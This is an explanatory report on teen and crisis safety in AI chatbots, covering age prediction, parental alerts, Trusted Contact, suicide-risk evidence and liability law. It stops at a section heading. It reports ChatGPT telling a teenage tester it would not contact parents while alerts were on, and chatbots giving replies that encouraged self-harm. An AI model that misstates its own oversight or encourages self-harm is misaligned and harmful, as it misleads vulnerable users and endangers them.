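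An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version loses some content but can appeal, while a 14-year-old wrongly placed in the adult version has no reason to tell OpenAI. This favors a low threshold for classifying users as teenagers, but 90 million adults would then have to accept the restrictions or send Persona a picture. Some of the additional teenagers caught by the lower threshold would also get out through the appeal, since an age estimate from a selfie can easily be 19 for a 17-year-old.

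The 12 million in the middle row is probably too high for the real ChatGPT, because teenagers who state their true age get the teenage version anyway. If 30 million of the 100 million had claimed to be adults and the model missed 12% of those, 3.6 million would get the adult version. But stated age is one of the signals the model uses, so it probably misses a larger share of teenagers who lie about their age than of teenagers in general.

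Common Sense Media's test suggests the share can be much larger. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and behaved like young teenagers, writing about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They sent about 1,000 different prompts over seven days, in more than 160 chats, and told ChatGPT outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but no account moved to the teenage version and no tester had to verify their age. A parent who saw such a reply might wrongly conclude that the protections were on.

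If the system caught 88% of accounts like these, the chance of it missing even three out of three would be below one in 500, assuming the misses were independent. But the accounts were new, and OpenAI's model uses patterns over time, so it might have caught them after a month. OpenAI also says it defaults to the safer version when its information is incomplete or it isn't confident about someone's age. That default would seem to apply to an account that is a few days old and whose owner claims to be both 19 and 13.

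### The planned adult mode

Mistaking a teenager for an adult does more harm if the adult version permits more. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. Fortune (2025) reported that he defended the plan by comparing it to R-rated films, which cinemas show to adults but not to children. The plan depended on age prediction, and Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) linked the January launch to OpenAI's preparations for adult content.

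The adult mode would have produced erotic text but no explicit images, audio or video. The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that all eight of OpenAI's outside wellbeing advisers objected when the company briefed them in January. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the mode.

OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic chat feature more than once. In late March 2026 it shelved the feature indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Android Authority reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. More accurate age checks would therefore have addressed only some of the objections, since adults can become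 dependent too.

In September the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the adult-content feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. OpenAI doesn't appear to have revived the plan since.

### Age checks at Character.AI, Google, Meta and xAI

Character.AI built a system much like OpenAI's to enforce its ban. The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* describes a model that infers age partly from the kinds of characters a user chooses, along with other activity on the site and third-party data. A user who disputes the result takes a selfie, and Persona asks for a document only if the selfie fails. PiunikaWeb (2025) found that the checks had not reached users outside the United States in November 2025. The company is bankrupt, so the future of the checks depends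 on the buyer.

Google offers separate versions of Gemini for under-13s and for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both "High Risk" and described them as the adult product with extra safety features. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) points out that YouTube, which Google owns, was using age prediction before ChatGPT. It is less clear whether Google uses it to decide which version of Gemini someone gets.

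The August settlement requires Meta to make sweeping changes to how minors use Instagram and Facebook, according to Wilkins (2026), *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*. Meta has suspended its AI characters for teenagers. Because the characters are part of those apps, the suspension should reach more teenagers if Meta gets better at identifying their accounts. It is harder to tell how much will change for the Meta AI assistant.

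xAI's checks looked the weakest in the January 2026 assessment of Grok by Common Sense Media, mentioned earlier. Grok didn't ask for proof of age or appear to use clues from the conversation, according to *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’*, a news report on the assessment. Parents could switch on a Kids Mode, but only in the mobile app, and Grok produced harmful content even with it on. xAI may have improved its checks since then.

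### Privacy

Age checks collect data about adults as well as children, and stored documents attract thieves. In 2025 hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 people who had complied with age checks on the chat platform Discord, according to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026). Discord said the hackers had breached an outside contractor's systems, not its own.

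In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files openly accessible on a server. The files contained code, not users' documents, but they showed that Persona could perform 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watchlists. Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, replied that the code already runs on every user's device and that clients choose which checks they need. Biometric Update reports that one of the researchers conceded Persona had fixed the problems quickly. Song's answer is convincing about the files, but OpenAI's users must still rely on Persona to run only the checks it should and to delete their documents on time.

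NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* notes that the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, has said age checks must be the "least intrusive possible". With age prediction, most people don't have to show a document, but the company has to analyse how they use the chatbot, including what they talk about. A ChatGPT user who objects can verify with Persona instead, where OpenAI offers that option, but this is also intrusive. An age range from the phone reveals less than either method, as does a selfie that never leaves the device, which is how Discord says its face estimation works.

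### Access and confidential questions

In *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, published in The Straits Times, Koh (2026) argues that age checks should be compulsory. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) calls age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms, so that children keep access to useful tools.

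Common Sense Media's failed attempts to trigger age prediction could support Koh's case, because they show how little a company may detect without demanding evidence, or Ambrose's, because they show how unreliable one kind of check is. But parental controls have the same weakness, since they do nothing about an adult account that a child has opened in secret. Safeguards that apply to everyone avoid this problem, because a chatbot that refuses to give anyone instructions for self-harm will also refuse a 15-year-old it has mistaken for an adult.

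Some teenagers need information they can't safely ask for at home, for example about being gay, about contraception or about a violent parent. If the teenage version refused such questions, or if parents could read the answers, the age label meant to protect these teenagers would isolate them. ChatGPT's current design largely avoids this. Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk overall but found its advice on coming out, puberty and family conflict generally appropriate for teenagers. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can't read the conversations, although OpenAI may alert them to signs of serious danger. Teenagers also don't have to show an identity document to use the teenage version, and requiring one from every user would shut out teenagers who don't have one.

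## Crisis lines, trusted contacts and alerts to parents

A chatbot can't stay with a suicidal teenager or take them to hospital. It can give them a helpline number, and the company that runs it can tell someone who is able to do more. This is what can happen after ChatGPT's systems detect suicidal intent:

| Response | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline details on screen | The model or a classifier | Seconds |
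| Call or text to the helpline | The user | Up to the user |
| Reminder to take a break | Automated rules | Only after a long chat |
| Human review | Software selects the conversation and trained staff judge it | OpenAI aims for under an hour |
| Alert to a parent or chosen contact | The reviewers | OpenAI aims for under an hour, including the review |
| Referral to the police | OpenAI staff, after a deeper investigation | No published target |

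The break reminders are rare. Common Sense Media's testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts to ChatGPT for Teens, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. In October 2026 OpenAI announced plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which a user fixates on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Ending a chat is riskier when the user is suicidal, because it may be the only conversation they are having about suicide.

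### What a helpline message achieves

In August 2025 OpenAI said it would add one-click access to emergency services. A distressed person would not have to copy out a number but would still have to decide to call.

Common Sense Media measured how often ChatGPT gives teenagers a crisis hotline. Psychiatrists chose 201 mental-health prompts that called for a crisis resource, and testers sent them from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the teenage version launched in August 2026. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23% overall, from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression. The share that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage version may not have caused the drop.

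ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD, where the psychiatrists thought none was needed. A teenager who keeps getting such messages may have stopped reading them by the time they need one.

These figures count the phone numbers ChatGPT gave but don't show how many people called. OpenAI's test scores are also based only on ChatGPT's replies, so they can't show whether a referral leads anyone to get help. Many people given a number may not call it. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, says that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others, and doubts that a chatbot can overcome their reluctance to reach out.

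The evidence on scripted replies has a similar gap, because the testers were adults playing teenagers and the results don't show how a real teenager reacts to a formulaic answer or an abrupt refusal. In November 2025 Common Sense Media found that chatbots gave suitable scripted answers in short exchanges. In longer ones, they tended to end with a question that kept the teenager talking instead of passing them on to a person. Nearly every ChatGPT reply to the 201 crisis prompts contained a question before the August launch, but only 13% did by September 2026. Some of the lost questions were useful, such as whether the teenager felt faint or had taken anything, which clinicians ask to judge how urgent the danger is. The replies also became about half as long but harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade level to a tenth-grade one.

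### How ChatGPT alerts a parent

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and the other must accept. The parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours, switch off voice, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. The teenager can't change these settings but can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if that happens.

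Linking also switches on safety alerts unless the parent opts out. When software detects possible self-harm, a small team reviews the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. OpenAI said at the launch that it would sometimes raise false alarms but that this was better than staying silent.

OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists two further triggers for alerts to parents: signs of disordered eating, and the closure of a teenager's account over conversations about violence. The parent gets a brief description of the type of concern and, where available, links to support, but no part of the conversation.

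The alerts that Common Sense Media's testers received didn't give the time of the conversation. A parent who reads one in the morning can't tell whether their child wrote the message the night before or three days earlier.

Meta's planned topic summaries and Character.AI's weekly emails were meant to give parents a general picture of their child's use, and a weekly email is too slow for a crisis. Meta also told Education Week (2025) that it trains its AI to connect teenagers with expert resources, but the teenager has to follow up on the referral.

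### Missing and late alerts

Common Sense Media created more than a dozen teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

The organisation's longer tests, which ran for weeks, did trigger alerts. Before the August launch, a 13-year-old's account sent 990 prompts, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource. The parent account received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts, 251 of them serious, which again led to two alerts. Both came within an hour of testing on the subject, but OpenAI sent no more as the conversations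 continued.

OpenAI disputed the results. It told Tech Times UK that it checks a parent's identity before linking accounts, which can take several hours, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). The checks matter because linking a teenager to the wrong adult could be dangerous. But some of the test accounts had been linked for more than three hours, so the delay explains only some of the missing alerts.

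Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without triggering an alert. The evidence for this is thin, because all four alerts came from two accounts. Those accounts were also paid, while the new accounts were free, so history wasn't the only difference. The evidence that explicit disclosures often produced no alert is much stronger. Common Sense Media also tested mental-health apps for teenagers, some of which phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

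Testers also found ways around the other controls. Changing a setting on the device let them use ChatGPT during hours a parent had blocked, and deleting a tag from the message let them leave the tutoring mode that a parent can schedule. A teenager can avoid all of these controls by never linking an account. Torney and Radesky argue, based on experience with social media, that such controls do little for most families, who either find them confusing or never set them up.

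### Trusted Contact for adults

Adults have had a similar option since 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the notice. It gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but doesn't quote the chat. Either person can end the arrangement.

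The warning gives the user a chance to speak to the contact first. OpenAI mentions no such warning to the teenager in its descriptions of its alerts to parents.

Few people may know that Trusted Contact exists. An NPR producer who opened a new account saw no mention of it, and when she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice mode and that adoption has been "good", but gave no numbers. In typed chats, ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone in distress. That could be too late, since the contact still has to accept the invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would offer it to every user before an emergency. In focus groups run by Now Matters Now, a suicide prevention nonprofit, people with experience of suicidal thoughts also wanted to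 choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

### Why most flags would be false

Suppose that a million people use a chatbot in a week and 1,500 of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. A detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (Both rates are illustrative.)

- **True flags:** 90% of 1,500 is 1,350.
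- **False flags:** 1% of the other 998,500 is 9,985.

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, about one in eight, are correct. The detector is rarely wrong about any one person, but there are so many more people without signs of suicidal intent that most flags are wrong. OpenAI compares the same trade-off to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A correct flag shows that someone gave explicit signs of suicidal intent, but it doesn't establish that they would have attempted suicide.

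A higher threshold would make the flags more reliable. If the detector caught 50% of the people at risk and wrongly flagged 0.02% of the rest, it would produce 750 true flags and about 200 false ones, so nearly four in five flags would be correct. But it would miss 750 people at risk instead of 150.

Human review lets a company keep the lower threshold without sending thousands of false alerts, but it requires many reviewers. For every million users, reviewing 11,335 flags at five minutes each would occupy about 24 full-time reviewers. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, so OpenAI would need about 24,000. If it reviewed only flags from users who had linked a parent or trusted contact, and one user in a hundred had done so, it would still need about 240.

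OpenAI calls its review team small, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. A team that size can review only a small share of what a sensitive detector would flag. This could be one reason Common Sense Media's testers received so few alerts, though OpenAI hasn't published its thresholds or how many conversations its reviewers read.

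### The parent who could have helped and the parent who is the danger

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her parents, therapist or best friend. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her mother, Laura Reiley, recalls that the family knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and attributed this to her job search. Rottenberg later died by suicide. Axios points out that a human therapist would have had to report the danger, which ChatGPT did not do.

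Her case is a strong argument for telling someone, but an opt-in feature might not have helped her. People who hide suicidal thoughts from everyone may not name a contact, and Lockman expects them to be more reluctant to sign up.

Some teenagers are in danger from their own parents. A Common Sense Media tester, posing as a 14-year-old girl with an abusive father, told ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. Tech Edition (2025) noted that OpenAI's launch announcement didn't explain what would happen in cases where a parent is the risk. A teenager can refuse to link accounts, but a controlling parent may insist, and would find out if the teenager unlinked them later. Each teenager can link to only one adult, so OpenAI has no second person to alert instead.

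Alerts may also stop teenagers from confiding in a chatbot at all. That is a loss if they turn to nobody instead, but may not be if they turn to a person. Being honest with teenagers about the alerts also matters. ChatGPT told one tester with a linked teenage account that it wouldn't contact parents, even though alerts were switched on. A teenager who believed this and was then confronted by a parent would have good reason not to confide again.

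Letting teenagers choose another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would address much of the problem. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring a trusted emergency contact for teenagers, with parental oversight, but it has opened its Trusted Contact feature only to adults.

### When OpenAI calls the police

In August 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. It then described an exception for minors. *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects "imminent harm" from user* quotes OpenAI as saying that it would try to reach the parents of a minor in distress, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. In late September, OpenAI was still working out when and how to do this. Neither its help page on parental controls nor its 2026 statement on referrals describes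 a finished process.

OpenAI published that statement, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), on 28 April. According to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*, Sam Altman had apologised days earlier for not alerting the police to an account that OpenAI had banned before a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". For self-harm, it listed crisis resources, encouragement to contact professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help. The policy for suicidal adults therefore seems not to have changed.

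The false flags are one argument for this restraint. If every flag in the example above led to a police visit, seven out of eight visits would be to people who had shown no explicit signs of suicidal intent. Human review would remove many of these mistakes, but a police visit is harder to undo than a text message to a friend.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, Bot Mutiny reports. The company gave no breakdown, so the total doesn't show whether any concerned a risk of suicide. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

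## Whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide

Helplines and alerts are meant for users who may already be suicidal. Some of the families suing developers allege more than a failure to respond. They say a chatbot helped to make their child suicidal, or helped the child to act. Public debate often merges three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
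| A chatbot gave harmful replies | The conversation itself, or a test that others can repeat | Plentiful |
| Those replies contributed to a death | The full conversation and the person's history, pointing to a different outcome without the replies | Partial and disputed, in a small number of cases |
| Chatbots raise the suicide rate | Suicide rates among similar people with and without chatbots | None |

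Outside tests have repeatedly shown that chatbots give harmful replies, and they continue to find faults. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports on October research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That looks high beside Common Sense Media's finding that only 17% of young chatbot users had come across anything unsuitable. Without transcripts, nobody can check what the teenagers counted as encouragement.

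Chatbots could contribute to some deaths without raising the suicide rate if they prevented about as many others. A real increase could also be too small to detect. About 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023, and chance alone typically moves a total of that size by about 200 from year to year, so a hundred additional deaths would not be noticeable. A rising rate wouldn't show that chatbots were the cause, because suicide rates in the Americas had already been rising for more than a generation, as Zhai and Shannonhouse (2026) point out in the Tampa Bay Times.

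### What OpenAI's 0.15% estimate counts

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but it didn't give a number of people. Sam Altman had put the weekly total at 800 million users, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*, so the estimate works out to 1.2 million people a week.

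OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer percentage. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a higher user count of more than 900 million. If the percentage had stayed the same, that would mean about 1.35 million people.

The estimate shows how many people confide in ChatGPT, whether the conversation helped them, harmed them or made no difference. It does not show that ChatGPT's users are unusually suicidal. In a 2023 government survey, 20.4% of American high school students said they had considered attempting suicide.

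Such estimates also depend heavily on definitions. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% involved real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, 23 times as many, touched on mental health at all. OpenAI's category is narrower than either, but its share could also change a lot with a different reading of "explicit".

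ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide even if it had no influence on anyone. The World Health Organization puts the worldwide suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week. Many of those people would have used ChatGPT in their last few days.

The same calculation works for young Americans. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8.2 million people aged 12 to 21 have asked a chatbot for mental-health advice. The suicide rate for that age group is roughly 10 per 100,000, so about 820 of these users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. This baseline is probably higher, since people who ask for such advice tend to be more distressed than their peers. A list of users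 who died therefore can't show that chatbots raise the rate.

### What a chat log can prove

A chat log records what the chatbot wrote, when it wrote it and what the user had just said. It can settle whether the chatbot gave a harmful reply and who first brought up suicide. It may also show that a detail of the person's plan first appeared in one of the chatbot's replies. If the person then acted on that detail, the log is strong evidence that the reply affected how they died, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have lived.

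To judge whether a chatbot raised someone's risk of suicide, an investigator needs to know what else was happening in that person's life. The chat log leaves out arguments at home, other websites and apps, and whatever the person never typed. But it may be the only record of what they were thinking, as in the case of Sophie Rottenberg, which NPR reported.

Developers often point to earlier illness or suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI did in Adam Raine's case. Such a history makes it more likely that the person would have been in danger without the chatbot. But the chatbot could still have contributed, because a harmful reply may affect someone who is already ill more than it would affect other people. Most suicides have several causes, and a chatbot could be one without being the main one.

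The public usually sees only the parts of a chat log that a family's lawyers have chosen. OpenAI argues that first court filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The company has an obvious interest in making that argument, but excerpts can mislead, and OpenAI could also quote selectively from the same conversations.

News reports are even weaker evidence. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. According to the review, descriptions of dependence in these stories come from journalists and families, not from clinical measurement. Reporters also rarely hear about people who confided in a chatbot and then recovered.

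### Distress as a cause of chatbot use

Gallup found that young people who use AI as a friend are lonelier, but this is a correlation, and lonely people may turn to AI for company.

There is good evidence that people in distress are more likely to turn to chatbots. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, and 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Among those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health, the share was 27.7%. If researchers simply compared these users with other young people, chatbots would look harmful even if they had no effect.

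Nearly two-thirds of those who had asked for advice had told nobody about it, so parents and doctors may not know to ask. The researchers say the overall share rose by almost half from 13.1% a year earlier. But *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* reports that the earlier survey took place in February and March 2025, so the rise took about nine months. The wording of the question also changed slightly between the surveys.

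Studies that follow the same people over time can show whether distress or chatbot use came first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This suggests that much of the correlation between chatbot use and distress comes from distressed teenagers seeking out chatbots.

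By contrast, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants remained at the end. If people who felt better were more likely to leave the app and ignore the follow-up survey, those who remained would look worse off than users in general. Both studies may also be right, since depending on AI for homework or advice is different from having an AI companion.

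The study that comes closest to measuring suicide risk, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), compared Reddit users who had taken up a companion chatbot with similar users who hadn't. Those with a companion began to write more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching users on their earlier posts accounts for some differences between the groups, but not for events that nobody posted about. Someone might download Replika because a relationship had just ended, and become suicidal for the same reason.

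None of this research followed young people to see whether chatbots changed their risk of suicide. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) found no such study when they reviewed the field in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. They work for Crisis Text Line, which provides human counsellors by text message. They propose following high-risk teenagers with several short surveys a day and linking the answers to their chatbot conversations.

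### Experiments on loneliness and dependence

Experiments avoid self-selection because researchers decide who uses the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Chatting had no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships.

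In a larger trial in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most became lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it than lighter users. But the researchers assigned only the type of conversation and whether it was by text or voice. Participants chose how long to spend, so this result, like a survey's, can't show whether heavier use caused the difference.

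In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who gave up AI became less lonely than a control group. The benefit was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but didn't depend on how much time they normally spent with AI each day. Heavy daily users should have benefited most if chatbots caused loneliness simply by taking up time. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so stopping changes more of their lives.

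The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes other experiments in which AI companions relieved loneliness. Talking to one helped more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned student reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the pairs of people had met briefly beforehand. These results could be consistent with the deactivation study if a conversation makes someone feel better that evening but months of use leave less time for friends, though no trial has lasted long enough to test this.

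The experiments also provide little evidence about the people most at risk. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so a trial of 183 typical users would probably include none of them. Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and under 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to company figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Ten minutes a day is therefore a fair test of ordinary use but not of the 3.7 hours a day that Raine allegedly reached, and an ethics committee would not let researchers assign a suicidal teenager to that much use.

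Trials measure loneliness because suicide is too rare to study directly. If the normal suicide rate is 10 per 100,000 a year and chatbots raise it by a fifth, a trial would need more than four million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Loneliness is a poor substitute, since most lonely people never attempt suicide. Suicidal thoughts would be a better measure, and they are common enough to study in a trial of practical size.

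### Evidence that chatbots help

The best evidence that chatbots help people comes from those built for therapy. In a trial published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested one called Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used it for four weeks and the rest joined a waiting list. Among participants with depression, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those who used Therabot, much more than in those on the waiting list.

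Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can exaggerate its benefit, because people who know they are being treated often feel better for that reason alone. Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations and contacted participants when they saw a risk. The trial is good evidence that a supervised chatbot can relieve depression in adults over a few weeks, but a 15-year-old using a general-purpose chatbot has no such supervision, and the chatbot lacks Therabot's specialised training. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a similar result outside therapy, in which a wellness companion improved college students' well-being over six weeks.

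In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford University, 30 of 1,006 students who used Replika (3%) said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers hadn't asked about this directly, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. But the study had no comparison group, and it surveyed only adults who had used Replika for at least a month. People who found it useless or upsetting had probably stopped using it, and anyone who had died could not answer.

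The 30 students also can't know what they would have done without Replika. A bereaved family that blames a chatbot has the same problem. It would be inconsistent to accept one kind of testimony as proof and dismiss the other, and both are good reasons to do better research.

For many teenagers, the alternative to a chatbot is no help. About 40% of American adolescents who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health care. In *Conversational AI and young people's mental health*, Schleider and Morris (2026) therefore argue that chatbots should connect teenagers with effective treatment. They say a bare refusal or a crisis number may not meet a teenager's immediate needs. Morris works for Koko, an online mental-health service.

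Zuromski and colleagues warn that a comforting chatbot could delay treatment if a teenager feels helped enough not to tell anyone. They cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none of whom reported calling a crisis line despite being referred to one. They also say that services like their own, in which people text a human counsellor, reduce distress in the short term, but that there isn't enough evidence that these services reduce suicidal thoughts or attempts.

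### What news coverage of suicide has taught researchers

Clinicians treat encouragement and information about methods as dangerous without waiting for proof in each case, partly because of decades of research on how the media report suicide. In a 2020 paper in the medical journal *BMJ*, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined the results of 20 studies and found that suicides rose by an average of 13% in the one or two months after news reports of a celebrity's suicide. Where the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. Reporting on suicide in general had no clear effect.

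The direction of cause is much clearer here than in the chatbot studies, because readers' distress can't have caused the celebrity's death. The rise in suicides by the same method also suggests that the reported details matter, not only grief. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and adapt the information to someone who has just said they are suicidal. That could make it more dangerous per reader, though nobody has measured the difference. The research is less direct evidence that encouragement is dangerous, since news reports seldom urge anyone to die. The closest parallel is coverage that glorifies a death, which reporting guidelines tell journalists to avoid.

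Another reason to withhold methods is that the most dangerous part of a suicidal crisis is often short. About nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. A refusal that delays someone for an evening can therefore save their life, even if they could have found the information elsewhere. Refusing does little harm by comparison, such as leaving a novelist with less detail.

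Media research has also found that stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis slightly reduce suicidal thoughts among vulnerable readers. A chatbot could offer similar stories or help a user write a safety plan, but few seem to do either. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which only 4% of chatbots' replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice.

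## What courts and laws require of developers

In a civil suit over a death, a family has to show that the developer's product or conduct probably contributed to that death, not that chatbots raise the suicide rate. Such suits begin only after someone is harmed, although the prospect of one may make developers more careful. Laws can require safeguards before anyone is harmed, and California, New York, Britain and the EU now have laws that do.

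### What a family has to prove

Families suing chatbot developers usually make several claims at once. A design defect claim is about the product, so under the rule of strict liability, the family doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Adam Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT failed the consumer test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal.

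Juries weighing risks against benefits also consider whether a safer design was feasible. Bloomberg Government reports that the Raines allege it was, because OpenAI already used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but didn't stop conversations about self-harm in the same way.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the family must show that a warning would have changed what happened. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, alleged that she would have kept him off Character.AI if she had known its dangers. Kristie Carrier, whose 24-year-old daughter died, wants a court to make OpenAI display warnings and automatically end conversations about self-harm, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). A judge who ordered OpenAI to end those conversations would be designing a risky guardrail.

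To prove negligence, the family must show that the company owed the user a duty of care and didn't take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable danger. In a suit over a mass shooting in Florida, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make in the Raine case if OpenAI's systems did flag 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm.

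All these claims require proof of causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the causal link between someone else's carelessness and the death, though they make exceptions. In California, a defendant's conduct has to be a "substantial factor" in the harm but needn't be the only cause. Evidence that a teenager was already suicidal therefore weakens a family's case but doesn't necessarily defeat it.

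### The ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

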